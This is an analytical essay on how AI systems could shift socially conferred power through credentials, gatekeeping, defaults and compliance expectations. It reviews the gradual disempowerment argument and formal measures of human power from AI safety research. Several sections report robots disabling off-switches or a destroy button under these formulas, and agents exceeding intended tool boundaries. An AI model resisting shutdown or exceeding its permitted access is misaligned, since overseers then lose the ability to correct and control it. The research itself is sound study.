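# How AI agents could shift human power by changing norms and institutional expectations

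## What socially conferred power is and how AI could move it

Socially conferred power is power that a person has because other people recognise it and act accordingly. For example, a shop inspector checks a bakery's kitchen and wiring and stamps a certificate. The bank will not lend to a shop without the certificate, and no landlord in town will sign a lease, so her decision settles whether the baker can trade on ordinary terms. Suppose a software firm sells the bank an AI system that produces a safety score from a shop's accounts, sensor data and customer reviews. The bank starts to accept the score, and a few landlords follow, since they mostly wanted to know what the bank would accept. After two years nobody asks for the certificate. The inspector still has her job, her training and her stamp, and no council has repealed anything, but she no longer decides which shops get a loan and a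 lease.

AI systems that score, rank and advise, and AI agents that carry out tasks with little supervision, could shift a good deal of power in this way without physically preventing anyone from acting. This matters for AI safety because some researchers want AI systems to protect human power and propose measuring it by what people can achieve.

### Ability, institutional power and norms

The inspector's case depends on a distinction between ability and institutional power, which Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) draw for systems of AI agents in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*. Ability is what an agent can physically bring about. Institutional power is the capacity to change an institutional fact by acting, and a social or legal framework has to confer it. Anyone can pronounce a couple married, but the couple is married only if the registrar does it. Marino and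 colleagues place this capacity within the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of legal relations, in which one person's legal power always corresponds to a liability for the person whose position it can change. For example, someone who receives a written offer to sell a field has the power to bind the seller by posting a letter of acceptance, and the seller has the corresponding liability until he withdraws the offer.

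A person can be able to do something without having the institutional power to do it, or have the power without the ability. Marino and colleagues describe an owner who gives goods to a broker to sell. If the broker goes bankrupt, he loses the power to sell the goods, but he still has them and can hand them over for money. If he sells them before any bankruptcy, he keeps the power to sell but has nothing left to sell. In this model, the broker loses his power because a rule ends it when he goes bankrupt. The inspector's case is odder because no rule has changed and no event has triggered one.

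The philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, defines a status function as a function that a person or object can perform only to the extent that people collectively accept that they have a certain status. Unlike a pocket knife, which cuts because of its shape, a twenty-euro note buys lunch because people treat it as money. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, gives the example of a village wall that decays until only a line of stones is left. The villagers still treat the line as a boundary they must not cross, so it serves the same function as the wall did. He gives the general form of such statuses as "X counts as Y in context C", and argues that they carry rights, duties and authorisations, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want.

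Conversely, if the villagers in the parable began to walk across the boundary, it would disappear even with every stone still in place. Something similar has happened to the inspector's stamp, although the town's register may still list the bakery as inspected, and only she can put it there. In that case she keeps her institutional power in the narrow sense, but loans and leases no longer depend on it.

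Why people keep accepting a status, and what would make them stop, are questions about norms. According to Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book on social norms, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is an empirical expectation, meaning that they believe enough others follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation, meaning that they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and perhaps will punish them if they do not.

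Because the preference is conditional, a landlord who has always asked for the inspector's stamp can stop asking without changing his opinion of inspectors. He need only stop believing that other landlords ask for it, or that the bank would blame him for not asking. People also differ in how many others must stop before they do, so a few who stop early can lead a few more to stop. These beliefs about others may be wrong, and such mistakes can sustain rules that most people privately dislike. Bicchieri cites a survey from the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed in Oregon would have rented to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

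She reserves the term "social norm" for rules that may require people to give up some advantage, and calls rules conventions if they merely help people coordinate, like driving on the right. The landlords' habit looks more like a convention. If anything, that makes it easier to change, because a landlord who switches to the score isn't breaking a commitment to anyone.

Norms and conventions contribute to institutional expectations, which are what people take for granted about whose decision counts, what happens by default and who must comply. According to Bicchieri, people mostly follow norms automatically, and Searle holds that status functions tend to work best when nobody is aware of them. So these expectations can probably shift without anyone deciding that they should.

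### Four channels

AI systems could shift them through credentials, gatekeeping norms, default procedures and expectations of compliance. The four overlap, and the inspector's case involves at least the first two.

A credential is a degree, licence, test result or other sign that others accept as evidence of competence or as a right to act. Employers and clients rely on credentials because checking one is easier than testing the person. Translation agencies, for example, might ask for a university diploma because they cannot judge the translation of a Finnish contract themselves. Suppose one agency gets an AI system that grades any translation in seconds, and uses it to find and hire good translators without diplomas. If other agencies see that the clients do not complain and do the same, the diploma stops helping a translator get work, even though her Finnish is as good as before. AI can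 also weaken a sign of competence by making it easy to produce. Once anyone can generate a polished writing sample, an employer learns very little from one.

A great deal can depend on having official proof of a right. Searle cites an example from the economist Hernando de Soto. In countries such as Egypt, many people hold land that everyone around them acknowledges as theirs, but they cannot borrow against it because they have no deeds to show a bank.

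The change in the translation trade benefits capable people without diplomas. It also benefits the firm that runs the grading system, perhaps even more, because the firm now sets the pass mark for the whole trade. If agencies also accept the AI system's own translations as certified, the system gains a status that only qualified people once had.

Gatekeepers are people or bodies whose approval others treat as necessary for entry, publication, payment or care. A scientific journal's editor cannot stop an article from appearing elsewhere, but her rejection hurts its author because readers look in the journal and universities count what appears there. Authors know this, so they revise to suit her. Suppose that readers begin to ask an AI assistant for the best recent work, and that the assistant draws on unpublished manuscripts as readily as on the journal. Some authors find that they get readers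 anyway and stop submitting. Hiring committees notice that good work no longer passes through the journal and stop penalizing candidates who have not published there. The editor can still reject articles, but rejection now matters much less to their authors.

Those authors gain, but much of the editor's power has moved to the assistant, since few people will read what it leaves out. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which treats AI as an additional pole of organised power in society, argues that AI systems that settle what is visible or credible in a field perform functions usually associated with regulators and professional associations. It also describes how robots in service delivery can shift control from frontline institutions to the people who design, maintain and update the system. If the same holds for the assistant, an engineer who adjusts its ranking changes editorial policy in every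 discipline at once, possibly without knowing it.

The third channel is a change in default procedure, which is what an institution does when nobody intervenes. It involves no rival source of approval. Suppose a benefits office keeps each claim open until a caseworker decides it. The office then installs an AI agent that scores claims, and to clear the backlog, a manager lets the agent's recommendation take effect after ten days unless a caseworker objects. Caseworkers may still decide any claim, but objecting takes time and someone will ask for reasons, while letting the ten days pass takes no effort, so most claims follow the agent's recommendation.

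*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how such an arrangement could become entrenched. Supervisors with heavy workloads have an incentive to trust the agents they oversee, and one department's method of scoring citizens can spread through other departments' agents until it becomes a general standard. Power over the outcome shifts to whoever wrote the ten-day rule and whoever tuned the score, perhaps a manager or an outside vendor. The agent also holds some power, because its output becomes the decision whenever nobody intervenes.

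Some socially conferred power depends on the expectation that people will comply with orders. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished the formal right to give a command from the probability that people will obey it, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents in organisations. For example, a warehouse supervisor might have the right to send workers to another loading bay, while a scheduling agent also sends instructions to their handsets. At first, the workers follow the agent's instructions only when the supervisor is away. Then two workers follow her order when it conflicts with the agent's, the day's performance figures fall, and the site manager asks the two to explain themselves. After that, workers treat her orders as suggestions, even though her contract hasn't changed.

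Power can also move upwards this way. A manager who wants something improper done needs clerks who will do it, and some refuse. If AI agents built to obey take over the clerks' work, nobody is left to refuse. The manager gains power because the clerks lose a check on him that may never have been in their job descriptions.

Whether the AI system itself can gain this kind of power is more contested. *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an agent pursues whatever objective people set and has no independent interest in securing compliance or consolidating authority, though it warns against concluding that agents are therefore neutral. The warning deserves more weight than the argument, because an agent can acquire authority without seeking it. Searle observes that a group can create a status without any rule. For example, colleagues who put off every decision until Sally arrives have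 made her the boss. A team that decides nothing before consulting its AI agent has given the agent a similar status. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) likewise holds that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to machine outputs, even where the machine has no human-like understanding of its role, though it presents this as a question for research.

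An agent may also gain access as a means to some other goal. Marino and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of how agents allowed to use certain tools can get past the boundaries their designers intended. The agents in that incident gained ability, not recognised authority, so the example is only indirectly relevant here.

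None of these shifts has to be bad. If the inspector takes bribes, or has never passed a shop with a foreign name, then it is good that an AI score lets the baker get his loan without her approval, and good that she loses power. Losing rules that survive on mistaken beliefs can also be good. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private conduct may decay very quickly once people learn how many others break them, and an AI system that showed the Oregon landlords one another's real opinions might have helped both them and their tenants.

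Who holds the power afterwards matters, and so does whether the people under it can argue with them. The inspector was unfair, but the baker could appeal against her decision or at least complain to her in person. If his score instead comes from a firm abroad that treats its method as a trade secret, he cannot reach the people responsible for it.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

A shop inspector's troubles are relevant to AI safety because of an argument in a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about misuse and about AI systems that abruptly seize control. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose influence over their own societies gradually and, in the end, permanently, even if no AI system plots anything and each does roughly what its owners asked.

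"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit acts such as voting and choosing what to buy. They have a more important implicit influence, the paper argues, because the systems cannot run without them. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, so workers have money to spend and firms make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens educated and productive. Officials apply the rules with discretion. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others bring the government down. If AI systems replace the workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, people lose this implicit influence, even if every citizen keeps the vote.

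Kulveit and colleagues support their claim about states with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such states can become more independent of the public and use their wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. The analogy gives the claim some support, but only for part of the mechanism, since oil states have still needed human soldiers and clerks.

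Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice this shift in power and stop it, partly because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. Firms that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion, and firms that hold back lose out to their competitors. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens have money again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them.

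This argument is about the power people have because they are needed, such as strikers' power over a factory. Recognition is a different source of power, and a registrar has it because people accept her signature. The two are connected if institutions tend to respect the say of people they cannot do without, which is plausible but is an extra premise. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, and the milder one, relative disempowerment, is closer to the inspector's case. Parliament's position is then roughly like the inspector's when the landlords stopped asking for her certificate. Politicians still pass laws and citizens still vote, but the politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

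*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive delay and bypass it, and that people then lose the expertise and standing they need to contest decisions because they no longer use them. In Sahoo's numerical simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and some related safeguards. These figures follow from the model's equations rather than from measurements of any institution, so they show only that the argument is coherent.

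Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios assume feedback runs only one way, with each loss making the next more likely while the public looks on. Historically, people have interpreted what a technology was doing to them, organised, and fought. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America struck in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Psychologists have found that people who feel a freedom slipping away often try to restore it, which they call reactance. Jedlička adds that early choices can lock a technology into one path, as with railway gauges, and that the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI so differently that a single worldwide slide looks unlikely. He expects AI futures to branch, with some ending in disempowerment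 and others in backlash or open conflict.

Jedlička's charge of one-way feedback is not quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether states, markets and cultures could keep one another in check and give reasons for thinking that the checks would backfire. His criticism about conflict is stronger, because they deal with revolt mainly by supposing that an AI-equipped security apparatus would predict it and shut it down. But his historical cases are weaker evidence than his argument needs. He grants that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that an uprising can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before conflict erupts, and he does not claim to offer a predictive model.

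One of his mechanisms may even speed up the loss of socially conferred power. He cites the bank run, in which depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, landlords who believe everyone will soon rely on the AI score have a reason to switch now, and by switching they make the belief true.

Kulveit and colleagues would need to find institutions that came to need people less and then became less responsive to them, while the people's formal rights stayed the same. They would also need to show that efforts to protect those people failed or only moved the problem elsewhere. They call for measurements that would help, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but that figure would not show whether anyone could still have overruled the decisions. Jedlička would need to show that resistance changes how institutions use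 AI and that the change lasts, even for losses that give people nothing obvious to resist. The writers knew what they were striking against, but the inspector, who still draws her salary, probably did not notice when the last landlord stopped asking for her certificate.

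## How AI safety objectives measure human power

Kulveit and colleagues call for measurements of whether people are losing influence. Some researchers also want to build such a measurement into the goals of AI systems, so that the systems avoid actions that leave people less able to get things done. The formulas for power they have proposed are capability-based, meaning they score an outcome by how much someone can achieve in it. The early formulas measure how much the robot can achieve.

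### Power instead of preferences

The more obvious plan is for an AI system to find out what people want and help them get it. A well-known formal version of this plan is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot work towards a goal that only the human knows, and the robot infers the goal from what the human does. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this works only if the human has one true goal and her behaviour reveals it. Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning. She may go for the train, the coffee stand or the exercise, and next month she may have another reason. If a robot decides she wants coffee and brings her a cup at home, it doesn't help her catch the train or get exercise, but clearing ice from the path would help her whatever her reason for walking.

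*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) adds that an AI system trained on people's stated preferences may learn to manipulate them or seek power for itself.

Heitzig and Potham take their idea of power from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be. They don't use a list of basic capabilities, partly because it is hard to agree on one and partly because an AI system would need a deep grasp of what each item means. Their robot needs to know only which states of the world are possible, how one leads to another, and how people tend to act. They hypothesize that a robot that never learns anybody's actual goals could be useful as well as safe. The drawback is that such a robot will spend effort preserving options that nobody wants. They allow for a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which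 goals are likely and gives those more weight.

### What the robot could still do

The earlier measures come from research on side effects. A designer who tells a robot to cross a room quickly may find that it breaks a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned vases. Since nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a general penalty from the robot's reward, the number it tries to make large. The penalty depends on how easily the robot can get from one state of the world to another:

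$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan for the robot, $N$ is the number of steps the plan takes to get from state $x$ to state $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, $R$ is just the robot's best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all $n$ states, compared with a baseline state $b$:

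$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(R(b;y)-R(x;y),\,0\bigr)$$

In a room with two vases, each whole or broken, there are four possible states. With both vases whole, the robot can bring about all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only the current state, and the penalty is 3/4. An older penalty depended only on whether the robot could return to the baseline. It was at its maximum of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase had no incentive to avoid breaking the other.

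The choice of baseline $b$ strongly affects the robot's incentives. If $b$ is the robot's starting state, the robot has an incentive to stop others from doing anything irreversible. In a simulated sushi restaurant built by Krakovna and colleagues, for example, the robot takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If $b$ is instead the world as it would be had the robot never acted, a robot tasked with saving a vase from the end of a belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and add a forecast of delayed effects.

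Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}=\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(\text{act})-Q_i(\text{do nothing})\bigr|$$

$Q_i$ is the most reward the robot could collect for extra goal $i$ from then on. The robot's total reward is its reward for the task, minus $\lambda$ times the penalty divided by the sum of the do-nothing values. Suppose a robot that does nothing could collect 10 points for each of two extra goals, and that pushing a crate into a corner would change these to 4 and 12. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8, and dividing it by the do-nothing sum of 20 gives 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' tests, pushing the crate reduces the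 value of a 1-point task to about 0.73, so the robot should look for another route.

Turner and colleagues penalise gains, such as the one from 10 to 12, as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off-switch. A robot that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch counts as a large gain in what it can achieve.

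They tested the method in five small simulated worlds, using randomly generated extra goals. Five such goals were enough to produce careful behaviour, which suggests that actions that ruin one goal tend to ruin many others. A version that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch, because the comparison covered one step and the shutdown came two steps later. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) successfully extends the method to much larger simulated worlds, using a single random goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends it to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts $\lambda$ during use, which gives guarantees on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

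In both methods, though, the best plan in the formula is the robot's. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes this point about attainable utility preservation, and Heitzig and Potham make it about both. Suppose a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the key. It can still reach every state it could reach before, perhaps one step later, so the penalty is close to zero, even though the woman who worked in the storeroom can no longer get in. One of Turner and colleagues' worlds contains a person who disappears if the robot bumps into him. The penalty can keep the robot from bumping into him, but only because his disappearance would change what the robot could achieve.

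### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005, which researchers have since applied to robots, people and language models. They developed it further in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008). They were looking for a general drive that might guide an organism when it has no particular task. Their idea was to treat the world as a communication channel. The organism sends a signal by acting and receives it by noticing what has changed, and its empowerment is the capacity of the channel, the most information it could send this way:

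$$E=\max_{p(a)}\,\mathrm{MI}(A;S')$$

$A$ is the action and $S'$ is the later state, as the organism perceives it. $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, the number of bits that someone who saw only the later state would learn about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions.

A man with a working light switch has one bit of empowerment, because the lamp shows which way he flicked the switch. He has none if the bulb has blown or if the lamp flickers at random whatever he does. A dial that sets the lamp to any of four colours gives him two bits.

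This formula does not include goals. Klyubin and colleagues argue that many things organisms seek provide them with options, such as sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money in the bank for a person. Status and money exist only because others accept them, but the formula does not distinguish the options they provide from those that sugar provides.

Empowerment can serve different purposes, depending on whose actions go into the calculation. Turner and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to keep the robot's own empowerment low, on the theory that less control means smaller side effects, but they object that the result depends too much on how the modeller encodes the actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the empowerment of AI agents in text games, on websites and in tasks with software tools.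 They find that it correlates strongly with the agents' performance, so it may be a useful gauge of their capability, but it measures nothing about the people around them. *Be Considerate* describes a third use, in which the robot's reward includes an estimate of the human's empowerment. According to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), research on this third use has mostly involved one assistant and one user, which leaves out harm to bystanders.

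Heitzig and Potham object that the measure counts outcomes a person could tell apart rather than goals she could attain. They also object that it assumes she makes perfect use of her options, so a robot that maximised it would offer her as many options as possible, however confusing she found them.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

They published a first version of their own measure, goal-attainment power, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). In August 2026, they derived a revised version from axioms, conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet. The measure is based on goals, each of which is a set of states in which a person would have what she wanted. The robot has a model of how the world works and a human behaviour model, which predicts what each person would do if she had a given goal, including the mistakes she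 would make and the norms she would follow.

For each person and each goal, the robot computes a number $C$. It is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it is the average of $C$ over the states that may come next, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma_h$:

$$C(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s')\right]$$

If the episode ends before the person reaches her goal, $C$ is 0. So $C$ is the probability that she gets what she wants, discounted for delay. If a woman is two steps from the clinic by a bus that always comes, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99, her $C$ for the clinic is 0.98. If the bus comes on half of all days and she has no other way to get there, it is 0.49. $C$ depends on what she would actually do, so it is also low if she doesn't know that the bus goes to the clinic, in which case a robot can raise it by telling her.

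Her individual power $I$ combines these numbers over all the goals she might have:

$$I=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) is 2 in their preferred version. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so two such goals give one bit and four give two.

Two examples that ignore delay show what the exponent does. In the first, the woman can choose between a bus that always goes to the clinic and one that always goes to the market. Each goal has a $C$ of 1, so the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 and she has one bit of power. In the second, one driver tosses a coin to choose between the clinic and the market, and the other tosses a coin to choose between the school and the harbour. She could end up at any of four places, but she can reach the one she wants with a probability of only 1/2. The sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has zero bits, the same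 as someone with a single bus that always goes to one place. With an exponent of 1, she would have one bit in both examples.

Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms lead to this formula, with some exponent $\zeta$ above 1. Several of the axioms are hard to dispute. For example, adding a goal that nobody can reach should not change the measure, and a person with one free binary choice at work and an unrelated one at home should have two bits. Heitzig and Potham choose $\zeta = 2$ by a symmetry argument. Someone who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits. Someone who gets one of the $k$ at random whatever she does seems to be in the opposite position, and setting $\zeta$ to 2 gives her exactly $-\log_2 k$ bits.

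The axiom that requires an exponent above 1 is more doubtful. It holds that a person gains power if their chance of attaining an unlikely goal falls and their chance of attaining a likely one rises by the same amount. Suppose a migrant worker has a 90 per cent chance of keeping his job and a 10 per cent chance of seeing his family this year. If the first chance rises to 100 per cent and the second falls to zero, the sum of squares rises from 0.82 to 1, so he has more power according to the formula, even though he now has no chance of seeing his family this year.

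Another axiom requires all goals to count equally, so the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into goals. If the market is one goal, the woman with two reliable buses has one bit. If each of its ten stalls is a separate goal, she has about three and a half bits, though nothing in her life has changed. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem and suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But then the result depends on how finely the world model divides states, which they name as another possible problem.

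They also work out how many options a robot should offer a person who makes mistakes. Suppose she is about 20 times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any other given dish. With $\zeta$ at 2, the best menu has about 19 dishes, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding dishes. However, the same model implies that she would get the dish she wanted from this menu only a little more than half the time. The formula gives some weight to reliability, though perhaps less than she would.

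### One person's last choice

The robot then has to combine everyone's power into one number. Adding up the bits would let it take from the weak as long as the strong gained more. Heitzig and Potham instead use

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $h$ runs over people and $\xi$ (xi) sets how much the formula favours those with little power. Each person adds a term to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. With $\xi$ at 1, someone with no choice adds 1, someone with one bit adds 1/2, someone with two bits adds 1/4, and so on. A person who already has a great deal of power adds almost nothing, so the robot gains almost nothing by giving him more.

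Suppose a tenant can stay or leave and her landlord can sell or keep the house, so each has one bit. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes away the tenant's choice, her term rises to 1. The landlord's term stays above zero however much power the robot gives him, so the total is more than 1, and no gain to him can make up for the loss of her last binary choice.

This protection holds only against gains to one other person. With a second landlord who also has one bit, the sum starts at 1.5. If the robot takes the tenant's choice and gives both landlords three bits, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In general, Heitzig and Potham prove that the last choice is safe against gains to $k$ others who start with one bit each if $k$ is at most $2^{\xi}-1$. For a thousand such others, $\xi$ has to be about 10, but their 2025 experiment used 1. They grant that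 such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it on the grounds that each individual has some minimal rights.

### From power to action

The robot also has to weigh power now against power later. It adds up a penalty for each future moment, with a discount, and averages over the ways things might turn out:

$$L=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_t\gamma_r^{\,t}\,2^{-\eta P_t}\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

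$P_t$ is everyone's combined power at time $t$, and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount factor. The exponent $\eta$ (eta) makes periods of low power count for more than periods of high power. With $\eta$ at 1 and no discount, two periods at 1 bit each add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, while one period at 0 bits and one at 2 add up to 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. The robot prefers the lower total, so it chooses steady power. The exponent $\rho$ (rho) sets how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty.

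Finally, the robot picks an action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of $L$ it can expect after that action. With $\beta$ at 5, an action that promises one bit more than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham chose this rule over always taking the best action because they think their formulas almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized the formulas might ruin whatever they miss. But they also point out in 2025 that a robot following this rule has some chance of flipping any switch within reach, including one that destroys the world.

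These formulas predict that the robot will ask once for confirmation before it obeys if a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. (The figure in the 2025 paper was twice, because its formula left out the time that the first round of questions takes.) The formulas also predict that the robot will commit in advance to responding to commands in a fixed way, because people can achieve more if they know what it will do.

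The predictions about switching the robot off are less reassuring. In one numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. If there is a real chance that she would use a button that destroys the robot, the robot disables the button. It leaves its pause button working only if it expects her to press it less often than about once in eleven chances. Being able to pause the robot adds one bit to her power, as any other yes-or-no choice would. If all goals count alike, the formula cannot value control over a powerful machine more than control over a lamp, as many people would. Heitzig and Potham reply, roughly, that the robot resists only when resisting leaves people with more power overall, so it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong.

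Someone who can do a great deal, but only through the robot, also gets a high score. This is close to what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason to leave people able to manage without it. Since the formulas contain no term for the robot's own power, the robot may gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it might share all its research findings even though only it can understand some of them.

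### Tests so far

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which figures move one square at a time. It contained one robot, one simulated human, a key and a locked door. The human's goal was to reach a green square behind the door, which the human could not open. The robot did not know this goal and treated every open square as a possible one. The software first learned how the human would move for each goal. The robot then learned which of its own actions increased the human's power, with $\zeta$ at 2, $\xi$ at 1, $\eta$ at 1.1 and both discount factors at 0.99. Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the human could pass.

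The last step is the impressive one, because nobody had told the robot that it might be an obstacle. But there was only one human, so the experiment did not test the part of the formula that protects the weak from the strong. The paper also reports no run with a rival objective, and a robot that maximised the human's empowerment might well have opened the same door. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper.

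Ellis and colleagues worked with real people, though with a much looser link to the mathematics. They trained language models to help programmers by suggesting the next piece of code. Their reasoning is that a programmer has little influence on the program while she types what anyone could have predicted, and a lot when she decides what comes next. So the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where a decision begins. They took existing programs, cut each off at a random point and trained the assistant on the longest continuation that satisfied

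$$-\log_2\hat{p}(\text{continuation}\mid\text{text so far})<\eta$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that a language model gives to that continuation. (This $\eta$ is a simple threshold, unrelated to Heitzig and Potham's.) The training data were attempts at 4,138 programming-contest questions, written by Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model. Nobody had to rate anything.

Gemma also simulated the programmer on 554 new contest problems. Working with an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, it solved 17.6 per cent of them when the assistant had received the new training, and 7.0 per cent with the best alternative. In a double-blind study, 18 people spent 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 with an untrained one limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they would rather use the trained one. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions and 6.18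 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from it. More people, 61 per cent, also found its suggestions relevant, but with so few participants that difference could easily be due to chance.

The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, against 333 for the other, and they were about half as long. People may have liked an assistant that interrupted less, and the study had no third assistant that made equally few and short suggestions without the training. The threshold in the human study was also loose. Its value of 4 admits any continuation with a probability above 1/16, while the value of 0.32 used in the simulations requires a probability above about 80 per cent. Ellis and colleagues measured preference, acceptance and deletions, none of which measures empowerment. The link to empowerment rests only on the argument for the training method. They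 note that contest problems often differ from everyday programming, and leave other kinds of code to future work.

These settings are very different from a bank, a court or a benefits office. In the gridworld, the door opens for whoever has the key, and no clerk has to accept the key as valid. The programmers needed nobody's approval to run their code. Computation is also a problem. An office with 30 open claims, each of which it can grant or refuse, has more than a billion possible states, even without counting the people who act on its decisions. Heitzig and Potham plan to estimate their measures in cases too large for exact calculation, and they call for tests with many agents and real people. They also want outsiders to attack the approach, because a robot could end up with a convenient but false model of the world, and they think its model of human behaviour is especially at risk.

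## Whether these measures register a change in expectations

The shop inspector's power depends on what a third person would accept, unlike anyone's power in the gridworld or the coding study. Her case is small enough to work through by hand with Heitzig and Potham's formula. They don't discuss such a case, so the example illustrates their formula but isn't one of their results.

### The inspector in numbers

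In a simple example, an inspector decides whether to stamp a baker's certificate, and the baker decides whether to go ahead with his shop. Each has two possible goals, since each might want the shop to open or to stay shut (the baker may have had a better offer elsewhere). With $\zeta$ at 2 and no discount for delay, the formula averages over the other person's possible goals for each person and each goal. In the inspector's case, the baker goes ahead half the time, and in the baker's case, the inspector stamps half the time.

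Suppose the bank and the landlords insist on the certificate. An inspector who wants the shop shut can refuse the stamp, so her $C$ for that goal is 1. If she wants the shop open, she can stamp, but it opens only if the baker goes ahead, so her $C$ is 1/2. Her power is

$$I=\log_2(1^2+0.5^2)=\log_2 1.25\approx 0.32\text{ bits}$$

The baker has 0.32 bits too, because either of them can stop the shop and neither can open it alone.

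Now suppose that the bank and the landlords accept an AI system's score instead, and that 90 per cent of applications pass. The baker can keep the shop shut for certain or open it with a probability of 0.9, so his power rises to $\log_2(1+0.81)\approx 0.86$ bits. For the inspector, the shop opens with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 whether she stamps or not:

$$I=\log_2(0.45^2+0.55^2)=\log_2 0.505\approx -0.99\text{ bits}$$

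Someone who gets one of two outcomes at random, whatever she does, has exactly −1 bit of power, and the inspector is close to that. Heitzig and Potham's version rules out negative power because it requires every state, including the present one, to fulfil some goal. In this example the undecided present fulfils none. Heitzig and Potham make the same exception when they compare their measure with empowerment. If the present state did count as a goal, each sum would grow by 1 and the inspector would still lose power, falling from 1.17 bits to 0.59.

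The measures also register a partial shift. If the bank goes by the stamp half the time and by the score the other half, the inspector has −0.28 bits. The baker's gain depends on how lenient the AI system is. If only half of applications pass, he is back at his original 0.32 bits. If 30 per cent pass, he falls to 0.12 bits, and both he and the inspector lose.

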